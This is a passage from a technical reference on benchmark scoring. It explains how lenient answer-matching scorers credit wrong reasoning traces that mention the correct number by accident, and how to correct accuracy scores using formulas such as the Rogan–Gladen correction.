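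Based on these counts, a careless scorer that searched the whole trace and credited every response that had reached the correct answer would distort the comparison between the models. The full-precision model's score would rise from 85.6 to 89.4 per cent and the AWQ version's from 47.0 to 74.8 per cent, shrinking the gap from 38.6 points to 14.6. Even the full-precision model's gain of 3.8 points would be about twice the top of the 1 to 2 point margin that Karki and colleagues suggest for EasyMath.

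The true number of accidental mentions is probably higher than the table shows, because a model that never solves the problem can still write the correct number by coincidence, and GPT-5 would have classified that response as another type of error. The AWQ result, however, is extreme. Larger models lost much less accuracy under the same method, and their traces grew less. The 26 per cent at full precision is a better starting point for an ordinary evaluation, though it comes from one small model on one benchmark.

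### What a model would have answered if stopped early

In other studies, researchers interrupt a model's reasoning and make it answer immediately. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, divided traces into segments at words such as "Wait". After each segment, they added a sentence announcing the final answer and sampled ten short completions. Many wrong traces had points at which a large share of the completions were correct.

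An and colleagues then looked for the earliest point at which all ten were correct. They cut the trace there, let the model conclude, and removed segments that contributed nothing. This corrected 15.6 per cent of the wrong responses from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7.8 per cent from another. They took wrong responses only from problems the model had failed in all four attempts, so a more typical set of errors might have been easier to correct.

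These figures don't count accidental mentions, and such a count could be higher or lower. If someone stops the driving solution after "180 ÷ 60", the model may answer 3 before it has written that number. If the trace contains "3, but that is in minutes", the correct number is present, but a model forced to answer at that point may give 0.05 hours. A scorer can only match what the model wrote, so neither 15.6 nor 7.8 per cent can be used as the share of wrong responses that contain the correct number.

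The method also counts a completion as correct if it contains the reference answer. An accidental mention is unlikely here, because An and colleagues limited each completion to slightly more than the length of the reference answer.

Two studies find that a model's answer can change repeatedly as it works through a problem. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarted models from intermediate points in their solutions to AIME 2024 problems. In some cases the original final answer was wrong but the most common answer from the restarts was correct. The restarts never turned a correct final answer into a wrong most common answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer at each step and found about three short-lived changes per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

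Some of these passing answers may be guesses. A model that keeps switching among four options will sometimes be on the correct one by luck when it is forced to stop, so a correct answer at that point doesn't prove that the model had solved the problem.

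## Probability models of an accidental mention

Karki and colleagues estimated how often wrong responses contain the correct number from EasyMath's questions and solutions, using a formula with two inputs. Measuring the rate directly would require reading many wrong responses.

### EasyMath's formula

For each problem, Q is the set of values in the problem statement and I is the set of intermediate values in typical solutions. In the apple problem, where Tom has 6 apples, buys 4 and gives 4 away, Q contains 6 and 4, and I contains 10. The answer, 6, is in Q. In the egg problem, the answer, 12, is in I because the cook starts with 3 × 4 = 12 eggs.

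Karki and colleagues calculate the chance that a response with a wrong conclusion mentions the correct answer as

P(mention | wrong conclusion) = P(answer in Q) + P(answer in I) × (1 − P(answer in Q))

If the answer has probability q of being in Q and, independently, probability i of being in I, the chance that it is in neither set is (1 − q)(1 − i). The chance that it is in at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − q)(1 − i), which equals q + i(1 − q). The factor (1 − q) avoids counting a problem twice when its answer is in both sets.

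Karki and colleagues suggest a q of 0.05 for word problems. If i is, for example, 0.03, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0785, or nearly 8 per cent of wrong responses.

Their average probability for the whole benchmark is 0.0419. To calculate it, they extracted the numbers from each question and its stored calculation, and flagged any that matched the final answer or a plausible intermediate value. They then used the values of q and i they had chosen for each category to calculate a probability for every problem, and averaged the results.

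If EasyMath has 370 questions, as its scores imply, 15 flagged problems would give an average of 0.0405 and 16 would give 0.0432. The published average lies between the two, so it must depend on the chosen values as well as the number of flagged problems.

Karki and colleagues write that accidental mentions "occur in approximately 4% of cases", and on that basis they take about a point off one model's score. But the 4 per cent is an informed guess based on the questions, and their calculation doesn't use any model's responses.

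### Testing the assumptions

Of the formula's assumptions, independence matters least. With q at 0.05 and i at 0.03, the true chance that the answer is in at least one set is 5 per cent if the 3 per cent of problems all fall within the 5 per cent, and 8 per cent if the two groups don't overlap. The formula gives 7.85 per cent, which is too high by at most 2.85 percentage points or too low by at most 0.15.

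More seriously, the formula assumes that every number in Q or I appears in a wrong response. A model that answers the apple problem with only "10" hasn't mentioned the 6, so no scorer could credit it by accident. The formula's estimate would be roughly right for a model that restates the question and shows every step, but much too high for one that gives only a final answer.

Karki and colleagues' prompt experiment shows why this matters. They gave Pythia-1.4B the questions in a plain question-and-answer format, then again with a sentence announcing step-by-step reasoning. Its overall score rose from 16.77 to 22.92 per cent, which they attribute to better reasoning. In marks, it rose from 46 to 80 out of 370, and 20 of the 34 extra marks came from word problems and complex sentences.

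Working through these problems step by step probably helped the model. But it also tends to put more numbers into the response, and the scorer accepts a match anywhere. EasyMath's formula gives the same rate of accidental mentions for both prompts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from accidental mentions.

The average also covers the wrong set of problems, because a model's rate depends only on the problems it fails. AceMath-1.5B lost 14 marks on EasyMath, 6 of them on large-number arithmetic. Karki and colleagues set q to zero for pure computation, which may include large-number arithmetic. An average over all 370 problems suits a model that fails nearly everything, such as Pythia-14M, but is of little use for AceMath.

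The formula also leaves out stray matches and correct answers that a model reaches and then abandons, such as the 3 hours in the driving problem.

Finally, the formula has no term for which model wrote the response or how long it is. In the MATH-500 experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, Q and I were the same for every version of the model, but the share of wrong responses that had reached the correct answer was 26 per cent at full precision and 52 per cent for the most damaged version.

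Lotfi and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest the same. The damaged version reached and then abandoned the correct answer in 197 of about 480 wrong responses, or 41 per cent. When they discouraged it from writing hesitation words, its traces became less than half as long and the share fell to 128 of about 400, or 32 per cent.

The pattern also appears across different models. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each step and made the model answer at once. DualMind-VLM and VL-Rethinker had similar accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images (64.4 and 63.0 per cent), but VL-Rethinker's traces were almost three times as long. VL-Rethinker had been correct at some earlier step in 37 per cent of its wrong responses, compared with 20 per cent for DualMind-VLM.

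Lucky guesses probably explain some of this difference, but luck is a much weaker explanation on AIME 2025, where the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Caldarella and colleagues found that each of the two models they tested had a correct answer partway through and a wrong one at the end on 33.3 per cent of all AIME 2025 items. These cases made up 80 per cent of Qwen3's wrong responses and 55 per cent of InternS1's.

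Every percentage is a multiple of 1/36, so the AIME sample was small. A forced answer also isn't the same as a mention. Even so, these shares are so far above the EasyMath figure of 4 per cent that it is a poor default for reasoning models whose traces go to the scorer.

### A fuller formula

A fuller version, which is this reference's own extension and not part of EasyMath, separates whether a matching number exists from whether the model writes it:

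P(mention | wrong conclusion) = 1 − (1 − q·r)(1 − i·s)(1 − u)

Here r is the chance that a wrong response contains the matching value from the problem, if there is one, s is the same chance for a matching intermediate value, and u is the chance of a stray match. Each bracket is the chance that one source produces no match. The product of the brackets is the chance that no source produces a match, so 1 minus that product is the chance of at least one match.

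If q = 0.05, r = 0.8, i = 0.03, s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracketed terms are 0.96, 0.985 and 0.99. Their product is 0.936, so the chance of an accidental mention is about 6.4 per cent. Setting r and s to 1 and u to 0 reduces the formula to EasyMath's.

The next table keeps the problems the same and changes only how the model writes. All the values are illustrative.

| Style of response | r | s | u | Chance of a mention |
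|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little more than a final answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary working | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.4% |
| Long trace | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16.8% |
| EasyMath's assumptions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.85% |

Two models can have very different rates of accidental mention on the same benchmark, so subtracting the same allowance from every model's score could make a comparison between them less accurate.

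Researchers who build networks of causes and effects call this kind of formula a noisy-OR. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) uses one for diseases of apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilizing or a warm autumn can each make a tree grow late in the season, and the formula requires that each cause can be enough by itself and acts independently of the others. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) describes the "leaky" form, which adds a term for all causes the model doesn't list. In the formula above, u is the corresponding term, though it covers only stray matches.

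Independence isn't quite realistic here either, since a model that copies out the question is probably also more likely to write down its intermediate steps. But the error is again small, because with the values for ordinary working the true figure must lie between 4 per cent (the largest source alone) and 6.5 per cent (the sum of all three).

Some evidence suggests that 0.01 is about the right size for u. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, the undisturbed model had roughly 6 stray matches among the 361 responses that didn't contain the reference answer as a whole word, or 1.7 per cent. When the model worked from another model's written notes instead of the original text, the figure was about 3 in 363, or 0.8 per cent. These answers were text, however, so the rate for numbers may differ.

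EasyMath's formula needs another factor, (1 − v), where v is the probability that the model reached the correct answer in a wrong response and then abandoned it. Using Lotfi and colleagues' figure of 26 per cent for v raises the estimate for ordinary working from 6.4 to about 31 per cent. The two sources already in the formula may therefore be minor ones for a reasoning model whose full trace goes to the scorer.

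### How the risk grows with length

A simple model shows how the chance of a stray match could depend on the length of the trace. Suppose the reference answer is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 999, and the trace is unrelated to it. If the trace contains N distinct integers in that range, the chance that one of them is the answer is N/1000. A trace with 10 such integers has a 1 per cent chance, the value of u for ordinary working, and a trace with 100 has a 10 per cent chance.

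Some real benchmarks have this range of answers. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, for example, has 45 competition-style problems whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. If a model failed all 45 and each trace contained 100 distinct integers, a scorer that searched the traces for the correct answer would credit an average of 4.5 problems.

N counts distinct integers, so it grows more slowly than the trace. Even if a model wrote integers at random, 100 of them would include about 95 distinct values, but 1,000 would include only about 632. Real traces repeat integers far more often, because a model keeps referring to the same quantities.

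Wrong traces seem to be especially repetitive. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counted how often the model Nemotron-4B, while solving AIME 2024 problems, recalculated something it had already worked out. Among the shortest fifth of traces, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in correct ones. In every group except the longest traces, the rate was 1.5 to 3 times as high when the model was wrong. A wrong trace may therefore contain fewer distinct integers than its length suggests, so doubling its length needn't double the chance that it mentions the correct number by accident.

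Assuming that answers are uniformly distributed usually makes the estimated probability of an accidental mention too low. *Benford's Law* (2013) examined textbook answers and found that their first digits roughly follow Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that the digits language models generate are also skewed towards small values, and that the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer is skewed even more.

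Accidental matches are more common when answers and traces favor the same numbers. The chance that two independent numbers share a first digit rises fairly modestly, from about 11 per cent if all nine digits are equally likely to about 17 per cent if both numbers follow Benford's law. The law describes data that span several orders of magnitude, so it may not hold for competition answers below 1,000.

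Very small integers probably matter more, because almost every trace contains them as step numbers, exponents or coefficients. Suppose a trace contains every integer from 0 to 19 and 30 larger ones, for a total of 50. The uniform model gives a 5 per cent chance of a match. If a fifth of the benchmark's answers are below 20 and the rest are spread evenly from 20 to 999, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 30/980, or about 22 per cent.

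The numbers in a trace also depend on the problem, and the model doesn't account for this. A wrong solution to a problem about factors of 360 will contain many factors of 360, and the answer may well be one of them. The chance of a match could then be far above N/1000, even if the benchmark's answers were uniformly distributed.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often sample several responses to each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is marked correct. This gives accidental mentions more chances to count, because a single wrong response marked correct makes a problem look solved even if the model never solves it.

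If each wrong response independently has a chance p of receiving credit, the chance that at least one of k wrong responses receives it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using EasyMath's figure of 0.0419 for p and 16 attempts per problem, this is 1 − 0.9581^16, or about 50 per cent, so the scorer would credit about half of the problems that the model never solved.

Further attempts add no accidental credit if the matches come from the problem text and the model always restates the question. Suppose that 4.19 per cent of problems contain their own answer. The scorer then credits the same 4.19 per cent of unsolved problems on every attempt. On a benchmark with 100 unsolved problems, pass@16 would include about 4 undeserved successes, compared with about 50 if matches occurred independently on each attempt.

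The table compares these two cases with the fuller formula, using the values for ordinary working. Under the fuller formula, a problem either has a matching value or doesn't, and if it does, each attempt has a separate chance of writing it. Stray matches can occur on any problem and are independent between attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Independent matches, p = 4.19% | Same 4.19% of problems each time | Fuller formula |
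|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| 16 | 49.6% | 4.2% | 21.5% |
| 64 | 93.5% | 4.2% | 51.6% |

Almost all of the later growth in the last column comes from stray matches. Without them, the figure would level off at 7.85 per cent, the value EasyMath's formula gives for the same q and i. The formula assumes that every matching number appears, which is wrong for a single response but nearly right when there are many responses and only one has to contain the number.

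The first two columns are the limits for a given average p, as long as the attempts at each problem are independent samples. Pass@k depends on how the chance of accidental credit is spread across problems. Undeserved successes are most common when every problem has the same chance, and least common when the risk is concentrated on a few problems.

The same holds for real successes. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of three problems. A model's chances of solving them on one attempt are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first set and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the second. The average chance is 53 per cent for the first set and 13 per cent for the second. But after 100 attempts at each problem, the model would be expected to solve about 70 per cent of the first set and nearly all of the second.

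Real benchmarks fall between the limits, at a point that depends on how much a model's wrong responses resemble each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight responses per problem and measured how often two wrong ones gave the same final answer. For example, if four wrong responses ended on 10, 10, 10 and 4, three of the six possible pairs would agree, a rate of 0.5.

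For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average rate of agreement between wrong answers was 0.509 with reasoning and 0.379 without it. On AIME problems the rates were 0.263 and 0.141, whereas wrong answers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999 would agree in about one pair in a thousand. The model also solved more problems when it reasoned, which could have skewed the comparison. But Althoubi still found a higher rate with reasoning in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

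Two responses that reach the same wrong answer have probably made similar mistakes and written many of the same numbers, so their matches are unlikely to be fully independent. The 50 per cent figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit for that value of p. However, Althoubi's results are about final answers and don't show how often a mention of the correct number recurs.

One way to model the middle ground is to replace k with a smaller number. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) does this for correlated attempts and calls the smaller number an effective number of independent trials. If 16 similar attempts gave only as many chances of a match as 4 independent ones, accidental matches would earn credit on 15.7 per cent of unsolved problems instead of 49.6 per cent. Choosing the effective number still requires data on how often matches recur.

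Repeated sampling also affects how far one can trust an accepted response. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system that keeps trying until a checker accepts a response, on two types of problem, one harder than the other. A response accepted early is more likely to be right than wrong. But each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is of the harder type, and after enough rejections, an accepted response is more likely to be wrong.

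When a model retries each problem until the scorer accepts a response, a false acceptance can become more likely than a true one within a few attempts. Suppose that on each attempt the model has an 80 per cent chance of solving a problem from the easy half of a test and a 1 per cent chance of solving one from the hard half. The scorer accepts every right response and, independently, 4.19 per cent of wrong ones. The first attempt has a 40.5 per cent chance of a true acceptance and a 2.5 per cent chance of a false one. If the scorer rejects the first four attempts, the problem is almost certainly a hard one, and the fifth attempt has a 1.1 per cent chance of a true acceptance and a 4.1 per cent chance of a false one.

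Repeated attempts can also give a model more chances to produce a correct answer without sound support. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) focuses on single attempts and majority votes partly because such answers affect these measures less than they affect pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

The usual method of estimating pass@k doesn't remove accidental credit. An evaluator samples n responses to a problem, counts the c responses that the scorer marks correct, and calculates the chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one of those c. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this avoids the bias that comes from putting an estimated success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 20 responses and one marked correct, the usual method estimates pass@16 at 80 per cent, while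 the simpler formula gives 56 per cent. But if the one credited response was an accidental mention, the correct figure is zero, and the usual method has the larger error.

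## Correcting an accuracy score

An evaluator who knows how often a scorer credits wrong responses can use simple algebra to remove accidental credit from a score. But that rate has to apply to the model being evaluated, and the correction also has to account for right answers that the scorer rejects.

### EasyMath's adjustment

Let a be a model's observed accuracy, t its true accuracy and p the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the scorer credits. Karki and colleagues use the formula

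adjusted accuracy = a − (1 − a)p

The correction uses p = 0.0419, the average calculated from the benchmark's questions and solutions. Llama-3.2-1B has an observed accuracy of 74.92 per cent, so its adjusted accuracy is 0.7492 − 0.2508 × 0.0419, or 73.87 per cent.

The formula contains a small slip. It multiplies p by 1 − a, the share of responses that the scorer marked incorrect. But p applies to all wrong responses, including the ones that the scorer credited, so the multiplier should be 1 − t. If the scorer accepts every right answer, then

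a = t + (1 − t)p

Here t counts the right responses and (1 − t)p counts the wrong ones that received credit. Solving for t gives

t = (a − p) / (1 − p)

For Llama-3.2-1B this is 0.7073 / 0.9581, or 73.82 per cent.

The mistake changes the corrected score by only 0.05 points here, but the error grows roughly with the square of p. If p is 0.26, as for Lotfi and colleagues' full-precision model, and the observed accuracy is 50 per cent, EasyMath's formula gives 37 per cent and the exact formula gives 32.4 per cent.

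The adjustment also combines an average over categories (74.92 per cent) with an average over problems (0.0419). Llama-3.2-1B's category scores convert to 267 correct responses out of 370, or 72.16 per cent, which the exact formula reduces to 70.9 per cent. Averaging over problems instead of categories lowers this model's score by 2.8 points, more than twice as much as the correction does.

Karki and colleagues advise readers to keep the original score and treat the adjustment as a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points. They are right not to trust the exact figure, since p is an informed guess. But a margin of error suggests that the score could be off in either direction, and accidental mentions can only raise it. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove this accidental credit. It only reduces the variation between runs, which for Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.11 points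 over ten runs.

The margin of 1 to 2 points also does not apply to every model. With p at 0.0419, accidental credit adds that much only if the model's true accuracy is between about 52 and 76 per cent.

### Why one rate doesn't fit every model

Pythia-14M, the smallest model that Karki and colleagues tested, has an observed accuracy of 1.85 per cent. The exact formula corrects this to −2.4 per cent, and EasyMath's own formula to −2.3 per cent. Accuracy cannot be negative, so the accidental-credit rate of 0.0419 is probably too high for this model.

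The model's category scores imply that it received six marks, two for word problems and one each for trigonometry, complex sentences, edge cases and multi-step reasoning. If it solved nothing and the scorer credited 4.19 per cent of its 370 wrong responses, it should have received 15 or 16 marks. It would receive six or fewer in only about one in 200 tests if each response had the same independent chance of credit. If the model really solved any of the six credited problems, it received even fewer marks by accident.

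Observed accuracy gives a quick check on any proposed false-positive rate. Apart from sampling error, a model's accuracy can't be lower than that rate, because even a model that solves nothing scores p. Pythia-14M's rate is probably no higher than about 1.6 per cent, its six marks divided by 370. The 1.6 per cent limit doesn't carry over to a better model, which may restate the question and show more steps.

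The rate of accidental credit also varies between categories. The scorer credited none of the 175 responses that seven of the weaker models gave to the 25 large-number problems. Correcting with the benchmark-wide average therefore probably lowers AceMath-1.5B's score too much, because many of the problems it missed were in that category.

Correcting every model's score with the same false-positive rate, p, can't change their order. The exact formula subtracts p from each score and divides by 1 − p, which only widens the gaps slightly. If accidental credit has put two models in the wrong order, correcting it requires a separate rate for each. For example, if model A scores 30 per cent with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and model B scores 33 per cent with a rate of 8 per cent, their corrected accuracies are 29.3 and 27.2 per cent, which puts A ahead. With a shared rate of 4.5 per cent,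 they would be 26.7 and 29.8 per cent, and B would wrongly stay ahead.

### Share of wrong responses and share of credit

EasyMath's figure of about 4 per cent is a share of wrong responses, but it is easy to misread as a share of credited ones. The share of credited responses that are wrong is a different quantity, the false share of credit, or f:

f = (1 − t)p / a

The two can be far apart. The table keeps p at 4.19 per cent and changes only the model's true accuracy.

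| True accuracy (t) | Observed accuracy (a) | False share of credit (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| 73.8% (Llama-3.2-1B) | 74.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 27% |
| 0% | 4.2% | 100% |

For a model that solves only a tenth of the problems, the scorer gives more than a quarter of its credit by accident.

Confusing the two leads to a wrong correction. Someone who thought 4.19 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's credited responses were wrong would reduce its score to 71.8 per cent, about 2 points too low. The same mistake would give the model with 10 per cent true accuracy a corrected score of 13.2 per cent, about 3 points too high.

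Precision is 1 − f, so it also depends on the model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with unreliable checkers, found that a checker with 4 billion parameters had lower precision than one with 30 billion. But each checked the output of a different trained model, so the gap may partly reflect how often those models were right, according to the study.

### Allowing for rejected right answers

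The formulas so far assume that the scorer accepts every right answer, which many scorers don't. Two rates describe a scorer that makes both kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of right responses that it accepts, also called recall, and specificity is the share of wrong responses that it rejects, or 1 − p. The observed accuracy is then

a = t × sensitivity + (1 − t)(1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

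t = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that mark other models' responses. The algebra is the same for a rule-based scorer.

Suppose a model has an observed accuracy of 60 per cent, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96. The true accuracy is 0.56 / 0.86, or 65.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 responses, about 651 are right. The scorer accepts 586 of these and 14 of the 349 wrong ones, for a total of 600.

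Correcting for false positives alone would give 0.56 / 0.96, or 58.3 per cent. The raw score is 5.1 points too low, and this partly corrected score is 6.8 points too low. Removing accidental credit can therefore make a score less accurate if the scorer also rejects many right answers.

### The claim that the two errors cancel

An accuracy score needs no correction if the scorer's two kinds of error offset each other. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) assume this in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They alter a small model's stored internal state once, before it starts to answer, to make it reason for longer. On GSM8K, they take the last number in the response as the model's answer. They acknowledge that this rule can pick up a trailing number from an explanation or miss an answer embedded in text, but write that these effects "tend to cancel out over large-scale evaluation".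 They give no measurement to support this.

A larger test can't make the errors cancel. More questions reduce random variation, but the scorer's average error stays the same:

a − t = (1 − t)(1 − specificity) − t(1 − sensitivity)

As Lee and colleagues show, for given error rates this is zero at only one true accuracy:

t = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

If a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, its errors cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or 28.6 per cent. A model below that accuracy gets a score that is too high, because the scorer credits more wrong responses than it rejects right ones. The reverse is true for a model above it.

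The six models that Belitsky and colleagues tested scored between 8.49 and 77.94 per cent on GSM8K without steering, so the same two error rates can't cancel out for all of them. If the scorer had the error rates in the example, the true accuracies of the weakest and strongest models would be 5.2 and 86.0 per cent.

Belitsky and colleagues mostly compare the same model with and without steering, which works as long as scoring errors affect both scores equally. But steering made the average response 1.8 to 4 times as long across their benchmarks, which could easily change how often the last number is the answer. When the models always chose the most likely next token, steering changed GSM8K scores by at most 1.4 points in either direction. If a model truly solves 70 per cent of the problems, a 2-point drop in sensitivity is enough to lower its score by 1.4 points.

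Measured error rates don't support the claim either. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite had no false positives on MATH-500 but rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers. At a true accuracy of 80 per cent, it would report 71.7. The imbalance between wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers is worse for stronger models, because they give more right answers and checkers accept a smaller share of them. That share averaged 0.92 for the long-reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested.

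These checkers don't use the last-number rule, but the similar flexible-extract rule scored Qwen3-32B more than 60 points too low in Jo and colleagues' GSM8K test, judging by the answers the model restated. For that model, at least, the rule must have rejected far more right answers than it accidentally accepted wrong ones.

Errors sometimes cancel for one group of items but not another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They had GPT-5.4 judge 65,704 pairs of criticisms and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The table gives the percentage of similar pairs before and after the Rogan–Gladen correction.

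| Who wrote the two criticisms | Raw | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 6.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 to 7.7 |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5 | 5.1 | 0.3 to 9.0 |
| Two different AI models | 20.7 | 20.9 | 16.2 to 25.4 |

With these error rates, the judge's mistakes cancel out when 19.9 per cent of pairs are similar. The AI models are close to that point, so the correction barely changes their figure, but it almost halves the figure for human reviewers. Someone who had checked only the AI pairs might have concluded that the judge needed no correction.

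A small net error can also hide many individual errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a judge of whether recommended products were in a shop's catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. These figures imply about 200 labelled items, so the judge was wrong on roughly 12 per cent of them.

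### Estimating the error rates

To use the Rogan–Gladen formula, an evaluator needs a calibration sample of responses marked by both people and the scorer. Sensitivity is the share of truly right responses in the sample that the scorer accepted, and specificity is the share of truly wrong ones that it rejected. People should mark whole responses without seeing the scorer's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it, as acknowledged in the paper.

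The labels must also describe the same kind of item as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that looks for faults in customer-service conversations, measured sensitivity per type of fault, but the correction formula requires sensitivity per conversational turn. The study therefore presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' labels cover only extracted answers, so they can't be used to estimate the specificity needed to correct for accidental mentions.

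The calibration sample adds uncertainty of its own. Write se for sensitivity, sp for specificity, n for the number of responses in the test, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of right and wrong responses in the calibration sample. The variance of the corrected accuracy, whose square root is the standard error, is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀] / (se + sp − 1)²

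The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainties in the observed accuracy, in the sensitivity and in the specificity. The denominator magnifies all three when the scorer is poor. The denominator's square root, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

In the example with 60 per cent observed accuracy, J is 0.86. With 1,000 test responses and a calibration sample of 100 right and 100 wrong responses, the 95 per cent interval for the true accuracy runs from about 59 to 71 per cent. The usual interval around the raw score is half as wide, from 57 to 63 per cent, and excludes the corrected estimate of 65.1 per cent. More than half of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity, so labelling more right responses would narrow the interval most.

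Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, about 141 would go to right responses and 59 to wrong ones, which would narrow the interval from 5.9 points on either side to 5.5. An evaluator who chooses responses by the scorer's verdict has to adjust for it afterwards. In a sample of only credited responses, sensitivity would come out as 100 per cent and specificity as zero.

In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, which is the intended rate. The usual intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy at which the errors cancel. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to human votes between pairs of chatbots, the corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models that are a few points apart.

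When the scorer is poor, the human labels alone give a better estimate of accuracy. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming the scorer can mark unlimited responses for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise than the human labels alone only if both are at least about 0.85. If both are 0.9, the correction is more precise when the true accuracy is between about 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, though one met the condition on an easier benchmark.

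Small calibration samples can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only 3 labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Kim and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which keeps the results within the possible range but hides signs of error. Pythia-14M's −2.4 per cent, for example, shows that the assumed rate is wrong.

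No correction works if the scorer accepts nothing. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged no faults although people confirmed 23, and the Rogan–Gladen formula returned zero or less. The same would happen with the six models that Karki and colleagues scored at 0 per cent on GSM8K. A zero caused by a failed extraction rule doesn't show which models are better, so the responses have to be scored again.

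### Sharing one calibration between models

Labelling responses takes a lot of work, and calibrating a scorer on one model and using the result for others reduces it. Whether this is safe depends on which quantities stay the same from model to model.

The Rogan–Gladen formula allows the calibration model and the tested model to differ in accuracy, as long as the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. A simpler method, which does not allow for this difference, adds the average human-minus-automatic mark in the calibration sample to the observed accuracy. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, and the tested model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, so its observed accuracy is 47 per cent. The simpler method gives 46.5 per cent when calibrated on a model with 25 per cent true accuracy, and 53.5 per cent when calibrated on one with 75 per cent. The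 Rogan–Gladen formula gives 50 per cent in both cases. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

But a scorer's error rates often differ between models, for example when one model mentions the correct number by accident more often than another. If two models each solve half of a test, the scorer might accept 95 per cent of right responses from both, but credit 2 per cent of the first model's wrong responses and 15 per cent of the second's, because the second writes longer traces. Their observed accuracies would be 48.5 and 55 per cent. If the evaluator then used the first model's error rates to correct both scores, the corrected accuracies would be 50 and 57 per cent. The correction would widen the gap from 6.5 to 7 percentage points, even though the models are equally accurate.

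Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If an evaluator corrects model A with rates measured on model B, the error in A's accuracy is

[t × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Both differences are A's rate minus B's. Here t is A's true accuracy, and J is the scorer's value for model B. In the example above, this is 0.5 × 0.13 / 0.93, or 7 points. The formula magnifies any difference between the models more when the scorer is worse on B.

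Fiedler also shows that this can fail badly with real responses. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions, a third of which were used for calibration. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. On the test questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma's lead in percentage points.

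| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
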